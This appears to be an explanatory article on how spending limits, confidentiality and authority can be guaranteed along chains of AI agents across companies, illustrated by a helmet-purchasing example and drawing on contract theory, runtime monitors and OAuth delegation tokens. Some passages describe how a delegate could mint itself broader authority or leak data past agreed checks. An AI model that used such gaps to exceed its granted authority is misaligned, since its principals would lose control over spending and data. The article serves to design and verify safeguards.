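# Guarantees along chains of AI agents that delegate to one another

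## What is a delegation chain, and what is a guarantee along one?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step towards a goal, acts through the software it can access, takes in the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, treats the loop as the defining feature, so a model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent. Here, "planning" means producing outputs that we would associate with planning if a person produced them. It makes no claim about what happens inside the model. A tool is software that an agent calls, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. It carries out the call and does not choose goals. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

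An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent. The party handing over the task is the delegator, the party taking it on is the delegate, and each handover is one hop. A delegate may delegate in turn, and the sequence of hops from the principal to the last agent or tool that acts is a delegation chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation does more than divide up a task, because it also transfers authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result. For example, asking another company's agent to buy something gives it permission to spend, whereas asking a program to add up a column of figures transfers only work. The buyer will want some assurance about how the agent uses that permission. A guarantee along a delegation chain is a promise to the principal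 that some property holds through every hop.

Two open protocols carry most of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another, whichever company built it. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*), and the project's own post on its July 2026 version puts downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Google announced A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. By November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, with 1.1 at release-candidate stage (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026)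 counts more than 150 organisations behind the protocol and describes live uses, such as Huawei's phone assistant handing tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. But the foundation is promoting its own project, and organisations that back a standard don't necessarily use it. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, recommends A2A but concedes that it "continues to have low usage", with the most advanced multi-agent work running on a single machine. In late 2026, the protocols allow a chain across three companies, but most firms don't run one.

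### The purchasing example

For example, a firm that sells equipment to builders might need seventy protective helmets. Its purchasing agent, A, delegates the job to a sourcing agent, B, run by a second company. B buys the helmets from a supplier and delegates their transport to a freight agent, C, at a third company. C books a carrier and pays the bill through a payment service, D. The chain ends at C, because D only executes payments and decides nothing, which makes it a tool.

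The firm wants three things. Total spending must not exceed 2,000 euros. A gives B a customer list so that B can match helmet sizes to past orders, and the list must go no further than B. The helmets must meet the safety standard specified in the order.

If the firm ran all three agents, it could inspect and reconfigure each of them. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance and contrast it with two looser arrangements. In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. The purchasing chain could be either of these, and in both the firm directly controls only A. It may have a contract with B's company but not with C's, and it may never learn that C took part unless B's company mentions it.

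### Authority, conduct and outcome

A guarantee about authority concerns what an agent may do. If D accepts payment orders from C only up to 300 euros, then C cannot spend 400 through D, whatever C's model outputs. Such a guarantee is strong because someone other than the restricted agent enforces it. An article from the publisher O'Reilly describes a similar chain, in which a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to execute it. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money, and the other two need only prove that they are entitled to ask. The author is developing a credential scheme for this problem and has some interest in making it look serious, but the article's hypothetical failures are plausible. In one, a finance assistant with access to a customer database asks a second agent to summarise recent transactions, and the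 second agent then works on customer records that no access policy allowed it to use.

A guarantee about conduct concerns what an agent will do among the actions it is able to take. B needs the customer list to do its job, so no lock on the firm's database can stop B from pasting the list into a message to C. The firm could ask B's company to filter outgoing messages, which would turn part of the problem back into one of authority, but a filter that catches names in a table may miss them in prose. Beyond that, the firm depends on how B behaves. The evidence for how B will behave is mostly its behaviour in earlier runs, and Reid and colleagues warn that language-model agents react to small changes in the wording of a prompt and lose track of a task over long contexts. They also distinguish the ability to do something under given conditions from reliability, which is doing it consistently across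 repeated trials. A demonstration usually shows ability, which isn't enough for a guarantee about conduct.

A guarantee about outcome concerns the result, here whether the helmets meet the standard. That depends on the manufacturer, a test laboratory and how the carrier stores the boxes, and none of these is an agent in the chain. B can stay within its authority, check every document with care, and still buy bad helmets because of a forged test report. A careless B can also buy good ones by luck. How hard an outcome is to guarantee depends partly on the task. Tomašev and colleagues single out verifiability, which is how hard a result is to check, and reversibility, which is how far it can be undone. A delegator can check a formal proof by machine without trusting its author, while open-ended research calls for a trusted delegate or expensive oversight. A draft email is easy to discard, but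 a financial trade is hard to undo. The helmets fall in between. The firm could send a sample to a laboratory, but the cost would make little sense for an order of 2,000 euros, and by then D would have paid the carrier.

The firm's three wishes do not match these three kinds one for one. The spending limit is an outcome, because it concerns the final total, but the natural way to secure it is through authority, by capping what each party can pay. Confidentiality of the list depends on B's conduct. Conformity to the standard is an outcome, and B's habit of checking test reports is conduct that provides some evidence for it. A seller can offer a sound guarantee of one kind to a buyer who needs another. For example, a seller may truthfully guarantee that its agent cannot reach the buyer's payroll system, but this does not help ensure that the helmets meet the standard.

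### Guarantees with conditions attached

Few companies will make an unconditional promise. C's company might promise that freight will cost at most 300 euros if the parcel weights B reports are correct. This is a conditional guarantee, a pair of an assumption *a* and a guarantee *g*, written (*a*, *g*) and read "if *a* holds, then *g* holds". C's company breaks the promise only if the weights are correct and the freight costs more than 300 euros. If B reports half the true weight and the freight costs 500 euros, C's company has kept its promise, but the promise hasn't helped the firm.

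Whoever holds a conditional guarantee therefore also needs a reason to believe *a*. Supplying that reason is called discharging the assumption, and it usually comes from another party's guarantee. For example, B's company might promise that the weights it passes on are accurate, perhaps on the condition that the supplier's product data are accurate, which would then be a new assumption to discharge. An assumption that nobody discharges is a residual assumption, and everything built on the conditional guarantee still depends on it. A certificate is a checkable record of a conditional guarantee, issued by someone who examined the evidence. Certificates can be combined only under their own rules.

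### Why guarantees do not pass along by themselves

Suppose A holds a guarantee about B, and B holds one about C. Transitivity is the inference that A can therefore hold a guarantee about C. The inference works for "is taller than". If Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, then Anna is taller than Carla, because all three comparisons concern one quantity. It fails for "is a client of". The firm is a client of B's company, and B's company is a client of C's, but the firm is not a client of C's. The customer list shows why guarantees between companies are more like the client relation.

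Suppose B's company has promised the firm never to disclose the list to outsiders, and C's company has promised B's to keep confidential whatever it receives. B's company counts C's company, its freight partner, as a subcontractor rather than an outsider, so B sends C the list. C's company keeps it confidential, so both promises are kept. But the list has gone further than B, which the firm had ruled out. The two guarantees use different boundaries for who may have the list, so together they don't guarantee that it stays with B.

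A limit on total spending does not follow from the same limit on each agent, even when the limit is passed on faithfully. Suppose the firm's order sets a limit of 2,000 euros, and B and C each keep to it. B buys seventy helmets at 25 euros each, for 1,750 euros, and C spends 300 on freight. Each is well within the limit, but together they spend 2,050. To guarantee the firm's limit, somebody has to divide the budget, for instance into 1,700 euros for goods and 300 for freight.

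Conditions cause more trouble, since the promise about freight costs depends on weights that come from B and that A cannot see. C's company also made that promise to B's company, which can waive it, renegotiate it or fail to enforce it without asking the firm, and A may not have a copy. A can still reason about C if B's company answers for its delegates as well as itself, C's company promises something at least as strong as what the firm needs, and every condition is met. But someone has to establish those facts separately, because the two original guarantees do not contain them. The O'Reilly article describes the same pattern for data. An agent with permission to read quarterly revenue passes the figures to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service to draw the chart. Each step looks acceptable, but the figures have left the organisation.

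### Who sees what

A would need information about what happens beyond B to establish those further facts, and the protocols supply very little of it. An A2A exchange begins when A fetches B's Agent Card, a file that lists B's skills, its address and the ways to log in. A then sends a message, and B either answers directly or opens a task with an identifier and a state, such as working, input required, completed or failed. Results come back as files or structured data. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the design treats the remote agent as opaque, so the delegator gets no access to its tools, memory, model or plan.

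Even the little information A receives is B's own description of itself. B's company writes the card, and Ghumare describes the examples in its skills list as "closer to product copy than to documentation". Version 1.0 introduced signed cards, which let A verify who issued a card, but a valid signature is not evidence of how B behaves. B's own software also sets the task's state to "completed". In the sample code in Ghumare's guide, the agent produces a result, sends it, and marks the task as completed, with no check in between.

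The tool at the end of the chain has an equally limited view, by design. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, the full conversation stays with the host, the application in which the agent runs. A tool server should receive only the context it needs and should not see into other servers. D therefore receives an amount and a payee from C, but D's operator can't tell from the request that the payment belongs to an order with a ceiling of 2,000 euros unless C's company chooses to include that information.

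| Party | What its own records contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its instructions to B, B's card, the task states, whatever B returns | How B chose the supplier, what B sent to C, anything about D |
| B | Its exchange with A, its dealings with the supplier, its exchange with C | C's choice of carrier and its calls to D, unless C reports them |
| C | Its exchange with B and its calls to D | The firm's original order, except for the parts B repeated |
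| D | Payment requests from C | What the payments are for |

B sees the most, since it sits between two exchanges, but nobody sees the whole chain. These limits on visibility are partly useful. B's company has good reasons to hide its suppliers and prices, and the firm's demand about the customer list can be met only if C and D can't look upstream. But the same limits prevent the firm from checking whether the list leaked.

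It is hard to say how much trouble this causes in practice, because few companies have published their experience. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes the experience of Eon, a cloud data company. Eon runs an assistant that passes questions to specialist agents, and it put some of these behind A2A, including agents that its customers build and whose source code Eon will never see. Its engineers found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, which mattered because the meaning of a term like "active customer" can vary with the asker's team and region. The protocol also did not carry enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. The engineers wrote an extension to carry that information, and they put the user's identity in a field meant for grouping messages into a conversation. Eon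 would choose A2A again, but its engineers say the identity workaround works only because Eon owns both ends of the exchange. In the purchasing chain, no company owns both ends of the hop from A to B or of the hop from B to C.

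## When do separate certificates add up to one for the chain?

Separate certificates add up to one when every assumption in one certificate follows from a guarantee in another, and somebody has checked that it follows. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and they developed it for programs that run at the same time and change each other's data. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) credits the assume-guarantee form of promise to a 1983 paper by Jones.

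The method suits delegation because it requires little knowledge of the other party. One of Abadi and Lamport's examples is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. One process changes only *a* and its partner changes only *b*. Proving that the first process works requires only one assumption about its partner, that *b* stays the same while *a* is the larger number. Similarly, the firm can't see B's plan, but it may not need to if B's company promises the right property.

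### One hop needs two discharges

In a simple pipeline, data flows one way, so it is enough to check that each program's output meets the next program's assumptions. Delegation sends a request out and brings a result back, so the request has to meet the delegate's assumptions and the result has to meet the delegator's.

Take the hop from B to C. Suppose B has found helmets at 24 euros each, so that seventy cost 1,680 euros. Three promises matter:

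1. B's company promises that the parcel weights it sends are right to within 2 per cent, if the supplier's product data are accurate.
2. C's company promises that freight will cost at most 300 euros, if the weights it receives are right to within 5 per cent.
3. B's company promises that the whole purchase will cost at most 1,980 euros, if freight costs at most 300.

If the product data are accurate, the weights are right to within 2 per cent. This satisfies C's assumption that they are right to within 5 per cent, so C's company is bound to a freight price of 300 euros or less. B's company assumed that limit in its promise about the whole purchase, so we can conclude, without knowing how C chooses a carrier, that the purchase costs at most 1,980 euros.

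In general, the delegator makes two promises, (*p*, *q*) about its request and (*h*, *r*) about the finished work, and the delegate makes one, (*a*, *g*). The certificates combine if *q* implies *a* and *g* implies *h*. Then *p* leads to *r* through *q*, *a*, *g* and *h*, so the delegator can offer the pair (*p*, *r*), which doesn't mention the delegate.

Certificates combine only if each promise is at least as strong as the assumption that relies on it. If B's company promised weights to within 5 per cent and C's company needed 2, the certificates wouldn't combine, even though both companies could honestly advertise accurate weights. Wording can also hide a mismatch in what C's company promises in return. If C's company means 300 euros before a 20 per cent tax and B's company has budgeted 300 euros in all, freight may cost 360 euros and bring the purchase to 2,040, over the firm's ceiling,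 even though C's company has kept its promise.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply contracts of this form to the tool calls of language-model agents. In their running example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The guarantee binds the agent only if the assumption holds, so any agent would satisfy a contract whose assumption can never hold. They therefore also check that at least one environment could meet the assumption. Their monitor gives separate verdicts for a failed assumption and a broken guarantee. On the hop from B to C, this would distinguish an overspend by C from bad weights sent by B, provided the monitor could test the weights. They ran the benchmarks themselves and describe the work as a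 first step towards combining contracts. So far, it provides a format for one agent's contract and a way to check that contract.

### What is left over at the end of the chain

The three promises above left out some conditions that real companies would attach. C's company will not want to bear a rise in the carrier's prices, and B's company depends on the supplier's quote. Here is a fuller list for the spending limit:

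| Promise | Condition attached to it | Who discharges the condition |
|---|---|---|
| C's company: freight costs at most 300 euros | The weights are right to within 5 per cent | B's company |
| C's company: freight costs at most 300 euros | The carrier's tariff doesn't rise before dispatch | Nobody |
| B's company: the weights are right to within 2 per cent | The supplier's product data are accurate | Nobody |
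| B's company: the purchase costs at most 1,980 euros | Freight costs at most 300 euros | C's company |
| B's company: the purchase costs at most 1,980 euros | The supplier honours its quote of 24 euros | Nobody |
| B's company: the purchase costs at most 1,980 euros | The order stays at seventy helmets | The firm, through A's request |

The residual assumptions are the conditions in the chain that don't follow from another party's guarantee. Here, the firm's ceiling of 2,000 euros holds if the tariff doesn't rise, the product data are accurate and the supplier honours its quote. Each further hop adds the new party's conditions, except those the chain can already meet. A new party can also remove an old condition. If the supplier signs a quote valid for fourteen days, its guarantee replaces the assumption that it will honour the quote, but the chain then depends on the order going out within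 that time.

The calculation is easy for someone who holds all the certificates, but nobody in the purchasing chain does. C's company gave its certificate to B's company. If B's company repeats the 300 euro figure but drops the tariff condition, the firm receives a promise with two conditions instead of three. The certificates combine soundly only if each company passes its unmet conditions upstream along with its guarantee, and the firm cannot tell whether B's company did so.

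*Composing Specifications*, an earlier paper by Abadi and Lamport, gives the rule for any number of parties. The whole keeps its guarantee under an assumption *E* about the outside world if three conditions hold: each part keeps its guarantee under its own assumption, the parts' guarantees together imply the guarantee for the whole, and each part's assumption follows from the parts' guarantees plus *E*. Here, *E* is the set of residual assumptions. The paper adds that this reasoning is circular and not always valid. The circularity does no harm in the table, because B's promise about weights doesn't depend on anything C does later, but promises that do depend on each other need more care.

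### Certificates with several variants

The table also assumes that the firm knows who is in the chain and that each party makes one promise, which either holds or doesn't. Makers of farm machinery had a similar problem with more at stake. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE developed Conditional Safety Certificates (ConSerts) for it and described them in full in 2013. *Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) explains them with a tractor and a round baler, a trailer that rolls cut grass into bales. The baler's software takes over the tractor's speed and steering. A baler's maker can't test it with every tractor, sensor and terminal on the market, so products then on sale worked only in fixed pairs that their makers had analysed together.

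A ConSert lists several variants of a guarantee, ranked from best to worst. Each variant has demands, which are safety requirements on other systems that nobody can verify at design time because those systems are still unknown. A variant may also need runtime evidence, which consists of yes-or-no checks made during operation. A Boolean function determines whether the variant holds, based on which demands and pieces of evidence are true. Safety experts or an independent body issue the ConSert after checking the whole argument by hand, and the machine then carries it in executable form.

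In the example, the hazard is a tractor that starts moving by itself from a standstill. Bystanders are often around near houses, so the guarantee there must meet a demanding integrity level from the farm-machinery safety standard. In remote fields, a lower level is enough. The baler's ConSert could therefore have three variants. The best allows full automation anywhere. The middle one allows it only in certain areas, and a satellite position and an annotated map can confirm that the tractor is in one of them. The default allows no automatic steering and no acceleration from a standstill. Because the default has no conditions, at least one variant always holds.

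When the farmer couples the machines, evaluation starts with the systems that depend on no others. They determine which of their guarantees hold and pass those guarantees up, until the baling application at the root can determine which of its own hold. The manufacturers in the example have agreed that the maker of the root application is responsible for the whole combination. Each maker has to consider only the systems its product depends on directly. This is attractive for delegation chains, because a company can rarely see beyond its direct dependencies.

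The same scheme can cover the purchasing chain. Suppose that the supplier's signed quote caps the goods at 1,700 euros and that the companies have agreed on these variants:

| Variant | C (freight) | B (sourcing) | A (the firm's agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Freight at most 300 euros; needs sound weights and a live tariff confirmation from the carrier | Goods and freight at most 2,000 euros; needs the signed quote and C's best variant | Buys without human approval, total at most 2,000 euros; needs B's best variant |
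| Middle | Freight at most 380 euros; needs sound weights | Goods and freight at most 2,080 euros; needs the signed quote and C's middle variant | Prepares the order and waits for a buyer's approval, total at most 2,080 euros; needs B's middle variant |
| Default | Gives a quote and books nothing | Gives quotes and orders nothing | Returns the quotes |

On a day when the carrier's tariff service is down, the live confirmation is missing and C's best variant fails. The weights are sound, so its middle variant holds. B's best variant needs C's, so it fails too, and A's fails in the same way. The firm's guarantee weakens from an automatic purchase within 2,000 euros to one that needs a person's approval and might reach 2,080. Freight may still cost 290 euros, but nobody can promise that. The firm finds out before any money moves, and A needs no information about carriers to find the right variant.

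The farm example doesn't fit delegation perfectly. Its guarantees only travel up, from the tractor to the baler, but C's condition about weights concerns the request it receives from B, upstream. For delegation, somebody also has to check the conditions that travel down. For instance, C's software could confirm that the weights came with the supplier's signed data sheet, and that confirmation could serve as runtime evidence.

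A bigger obstacle is that guarantees and demands can match only if an industry has standardised the properties they refer to, and an Agent Card lists skills, whereas a ConSert lists guarantees. Evidence to support a certificate is also harder to get. After more than ten years of work on ConSerts, Schneider, Reich and colleagues write in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) that engineers still lack strong evidence that a machine-learned component will always function as intended. They recommend making other, simpler channels responsible for safety. For the purchasing chain, that would mean certifying D's payment cap and leaving C's judgement out of the certificate. They also point out that a combination of safe systems isn't automatically safe. Safety is a property of the whole application in its context, so one system has to act as the root. The inventors' group has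 done much of the published work on ConSerts, and *Engineering conditional safety certificates for open adaptive systems* (2013) describes a feasibility study with the farm industry, which is some way from routine use even there.

### When two promises depend on each other

Crossing out matched conditions can go wrong. Suppose B's company promises to hold its price as long as the firm leaves the order unchanged, and the firm promises to leave the order unchanged as long as B's company holds its price. Each condition matches the other side's promise, so both are crossed out, and the chain's guarantee seems to depend on nothing outside the chain. Crossing out both conditions is sometimes valid, and Abadi and Lamport use a very small example to show when.

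Suppose two variables, *c* and *d*, both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*. The first process guarantees that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and the second guarantees the same with the variables swapped. Together, they keep both variables at 0. The first process also guarantees that *c* eventually equals 1 if *d* eventually equals 1, because copying a 1 sets *c* to 1, and the second again guarantees the same with the variables swapped. But both variables stay at 0 forever, so this second pair of guarantees does not ensure that *c* and *d* eventually equal 1.

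The promise "always 0" can only be broken at a particular moment, which makes it what computer scientists call a safety property. Whichever process changed its variable first would break its promise while the other was still keeping its own, so neither can go first. The promise "eventually 1" is broken by what Abadi and Lamport call "sins of omission", which happen at no particular moment, so neither process is ever the first to break it. The same problem can arise in the purchase. If the firm will pay once the helmets have shipped, and B's company will ship once the firm has paid, both can keep their word indefinitely while the builders go without helmets.

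Safety properties aren't enough by themselves, because the timing of the promises matters too. Abadi and Lamport explain that they had earlier written such a promise as a plain implication, "if *E* holds, then *M* holds", and later found this too weak. Say B's company raises its price on Monday and the firm changes its order on Tuesday. Judged over the whole week, B's company didn't break its promise, because the firm changed its order, and the firm didn't break its promise either, because the price went up. Abadi and Lamport therefore require *M* to stay true at least one step longer than *E* does. The price and the order are both unchanged at the start. If both have stayed unchanged up to some step, the price must hold for one more step because the order hasn't changed yet, and the order must hold for one more step because the price hasn't. So both hold at every step.

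In *A Logical View of Composition*, Abadi and Plotkin confirm that the circular rule is unsound in general but sound for safety properties under extra hypotheses. The later *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several of the sound circular rules are incomplete, so some true properties of a combined system can't be proved with them. It gives a complete rule, and shows how to turn proofs by its circular rules into non-circular ones and back.

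Companies that delegate to each other would do well to make that conversion, because the "one step longer" condition depends on everyone agreeing on the order of events. The firm and B's company exchange messages over a network, so each could change its side of the arrangement while the other's notice was still in transit, and each could sincerely believe the other moved first. An unconditional offer avoids the problem. If B's company promises to hold the price for fourteen days whatever the firm does, the firm's promise can depend on that one without circularity.

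### Four conditions for a hop between language-model agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies this reasoning to language-model agents. Each contract contains preconditions, which must hold before the agent starts; invariants, which must hold in every state it passes through; governance constraints on its actions, such as spending limits and prohibited tools; and recovery steps to take after it breaks a minor rule. The paper's theorem is about two agents, where the first passes its output to the second. If both keep their contracts and four conditions hold, the pair keeps a combined contract. This contract contains the first agent's preconditions, both agents' invariants and governance constraints, and a handoff invariant, which must hold when the first agent passes its work to the second. The theorem covers only one-way pipelines, so a delegation counts as two pipelines,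 one for the request and one for the result.

Interface compatibility requires the upstream agent's output to be of a type the downstream agent accepts. For ordinary programs this catches many mistakes. But language-model agents often exchange plain text, and an agent that reads text accepts any text, so the condition can hold whatever the text contains. Structured data helps a little, but if B sends a weight of 400 in a number field, the type is right whether B meant grams or kilograms, unless the type specifies the unit.

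Assumption discharge is the familiar condition that what the upstream agent leaves behind, together with the handoff invariant, must imply the downstream agent's precondition. Bhardwaj defines what the agent leaves behind as the states that satisfy its invariants. B's invariants might be that it leaks no customer names and uses only approved suppliers, and neither implies that the weights are right. The handoff invariant alone must then ensure that they are, but whoever writes it will be tempted to write something a program can check, such as "the weight field contains a positive number". C's price depends on the weights being right, so their correctness becomes a residual assumption that appears in neither contract.

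The result that C returns to B can also fail to meet B's assumptions. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts for agents, including for sub-tasks delegated by another agent, that accept a whole class of outcomes, such as abstaining with reasons or escalating to a person. This is sensible for an agent considered alone, since nobody wants it to guess. But if B's promise assumes that a carrier is booked, C can keep its contract by escalating and still leave that assumption unmet. B's contract therefore has to cover every outcome that C's contract accepts.

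Governance consistency causes the most trouble for delegation. It requires that the downstream agent's constraints prohibit nothing that the upstream agent's constraints allow. Bhardwaj counts an action as prohibited if it breaks at least one constraint and as allowed otherwise, so the downstream agent must be allowed to do everything the upstream agent may do. The purchasing chain fails this condition because B may pay a supplier 1,680 euros, while C's cap is 300. Yet the firm wants that difference, because a freight agent should not be buying helmets. The condition is there because the combined contract applies both sets of constraints to every action either agent takes, so B's payment would break C's cap. A version suited to delegation would bind each agent only by its own constraints and check for conflicts only among the actions that the request calls for. Real conflicts would still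 violate it, for example if B asked C to pay a carrier 300 euros and C's own company had capped its payments at 250.

The last condition, recovery independence, requires the downstream precondition to hold after any recovery step upstream. Suppose B has a minor rule that messages should be brief. B breaks it, and the recovery step prompts the model again for a shorter message. The new message leaves out the weights, so C's precondition fails because of an unrelated repair. The condition covers every possible state, and nobody can show that a language model will keep the weights in every new message. One can instead check the precondition again after each recovery, just before the handover. This replaces a proof made in advance with a check at run time, and some orders will stop at that check.

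Besides the four conditions, the theorem assumes that agents keep their contracts on every run. Bhardwaj calls this assumption too stringent for language models and moves on to a probabilistic version, which needs a fifth condition about independence. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) warns against merging this condition with the other four. The deterministic theorem still applies where software outside the model enforces the constraint, as with a payment cap in D.

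A delegator such as the firm in the purchasing chain has contracts for the parts and needs one for the whole, but not every composition theorem in this literature goes in that direction. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), the part that a proof assistant has checked shows that if a run keeps the combined contract, it also keeps each component contract.

### Where the rule stops working

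All of this assumes that the companies can write the property as a test a machine can run. Xiao and colleagues build their contracts from such tests: whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, how many calls it has made. Budgets are well suited to this. *Agent Contracts* (2026) applies conservation laws to them, so the budgets an agent hands to its delegates cannot add up to more than its own. The purchasing chain needed this rule to divide its 2,000 euros. It is much harder to write a test for whether B chose a reputable supplier, or whether a friendly sentence to C reveals who the customers are. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* offers only best-effort protection for the meaning of what an agent sends, which its theorems do not cover. It also does not claim to repair a badly written policy. If the firm forgot to write that C's company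 counts as an outsider, a monitor will enforce the contract as written and let the customer list go to C.

A contract can require a grader's approval of the work instead of the property itself. The reasoning along the chain then holds, but it establishes only that the grader approved. Concluding that a supplier is reputable because the grader approved it requires a further assumption about the grader, which belongs on the list of residual assumptions. If the grader is a language model, that assumption may be the weakest on the list.

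Even correct, checkable contracts can miss side effects outside the interface. Suppose B and C pay through D from a single prepaid account. C's contract covers freight prices and B's covers goods. If C books freight first, the balance may no longer cover B's payment to the supplier, even though C stayed within its cap. The rule doesn't catch this because it can discharge only written assumptions, and B's company didn't think to write one about the balance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proves that an agent's calls stay within a contract, has a similar limit because its theorem assumes that its models cover every state the system can reach, including through outside interactions.

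Finally, B may choose its delegate after the companies have issued their certificates. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit a certificate's scope to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents under which it was obtained. This seems right for a certificate that rests on test runs, because if C's company replaces its model, the old runs are evidence about a different agent. The limit also means that a certificate for the chain A, B, C lapses when B switches to a cheaper freight agent. The contracts in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* are likewise fixed for one engagement, and the paper leaves mid-engagement updates to future work.

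ConSerts handle this better because they set requirements for a role without naming the company that fills it. Any freight agent will do if its guarantee implies what B's variant requires. The drawback, as Schneider, Reich and colleagues acknowledge, is that engineers must foresee the variants when they write the certificate. Suppose the cheaper agent's company offers freight at 250 euros "subject to reweighing at the depot". That may well be the better deal, but none of B's variants covers a price that can change after booking. B and then A fall back to their defaults, and the firm gets a list of quotes instead of the helmets it wanted.

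## Can an agent pass on more authority than it was given?

An agent can't pass on a permission it lacks if the service at the end of the chain checks every delegation. It can still give its delegates a combined spending limit higher than its own, because the usual check compares each delegate's limit with the delegator's but doesn't add the delegates' limits together. This matters for the purchasing chain because the payment cap that D enforces is the most dependable part of any certificate, and D has to learn the cap from a request that reaches it through two other companies.

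### Tokens and token exchange

D needs proof that C may spend the firm's money. Web services use tokens for this, because if the firm sent its banking password down the chain, B and C could do everything the firm can do. A token is a short piece of data that a program sends with a request. Its entries, called claims, state the issuer, the party it concerns, the actions it permits and its expiry time. The issuer signs the token with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it.

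OAuth is the most widely used system for issuing such tokens. When someone lets a calendar app read her email, she approves the access at an authorisation server. The server gives the app a token with a limited scope, such as read-only access to the mailbox, and the mail service checks that token on every request. This works well for one user, one app and one service.

In a delegation chain, an agent can use RFC 8693, an OAuth extension from 2020, to present its token to the authorisation server and get a new one issued for the next agent. As Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung explain in *AI Identity* (2026), the new token records the user under a "sub" claim and the acting agent under a separate "act" claim, so the agent doesn't have to pose as the user. Further exchanges nest the earlier actors inside the "act" claim. In the purchasing chain, C's token would have the firm under "sub" and C under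 "act", with B nested inside C's entry and A inside B's.

The standard's record of a delegation chain is only a list of names. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, points out that the standard tells a recipient to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor, and that the nested names are history for an auditor. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, add that the authorisation server alone writes the list, without proof from the agents on it, and that the list omits the limits that applied at each hop.

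Suppose A allowed B to spend 1,500 euros, and C's token allows 2,000. The token lists all three agents correctly but doesn't include B's limit, so D can't tell that C's is higher. A careful authorisation server would refuse to issue that token, but D has to trust that the server was careful. In a chain across three companies, D may have to trust three such servers.

### Narrowing the grant at every hop

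In an attenuated chain, D can check the limits itself. Each delegator issues a token with limits at least as tight as those on its own token, links the two, and passes on the whole sequence. D then checks each token back to the first, which must come from a party D trusts. Macaroons, a credential design from 2014, already let a holder add restrictions to a token without asking the issuer. But checking a macaroon requires the same secret as making one, so any service that can check one can also forge one. Newer designs mostly avoid this problem by using public-key signatures.

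Asor's proposal is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises OAuth, and it sets out the check in detail. Each token lists permitted actions and targets, any numerical limits, an expiry time, its position in the chain and its holder's key. Every token after the first also contains a hash of its parent, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the parent changes. The service that receives a request takes these steps and refuses at the first failure:

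1. Verify the signature on every token, and verify the first against a key the service already trusts.
2. Recompute each parent's hash and compare it with the one in the child.
3. Check that the chain is no longer than the first token allows.
4. Check that each token's authority lies within its parent's.
5. Check that no token has expired and that no child outlives its parent.
6. Check that the sender holds the private key that matches the last token.
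7. Look up every token in a stored list of revoked tokens.
8. Check that the requested action lies within the last token.

Step 4 requires a child token's actions and targets to be subsets of its parent's, and its maximum to be no higher. Any limit in the parent must also appear in the child, because an omitted limit means no limit. The hash in step 2 prevents splicing, where someone presents a child token alongside a broader token that isn't its real parent.

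The published steps specify whose key must verify the first token, but not whose key must have signed the later ones. Unless one trusted server issues every token, each later token should be signed with the key of whoever held its parent. Without that rule, B could use A's token, which it receives as part of the chain, to create a new child token for itself, for 2,000 euros instead of 1,500.

### Three designs

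*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, which keeps the whole delegation chain in one token. It uses Biscuit, an existing token format in which holders can add signed blocks but not remove them. The party that starts the chain signs the first block, which sets the permitted tools, a budget ceiling, an expiry time and a maximum number of hops (three by default). Each delegator then adds and signs a block that names the delegate, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for the delegation. The delegator doesn't need to contact a server. The verifier evaluates all the blocks together, so a later block can't lift an earlier restriction.

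This adds very little data or delay. Each hop adds 340 to 380 bytes. After five hops, the token is under 2.5 kilobytes, and checking it takes 0.45 milliseconds in the Python version and 0.75 in the Rust version. In ten runs with two agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.75 seconds. Prakash ran everything on one machine, so the figures exclude network delays, but even a much slower check would take little time compared with the models.

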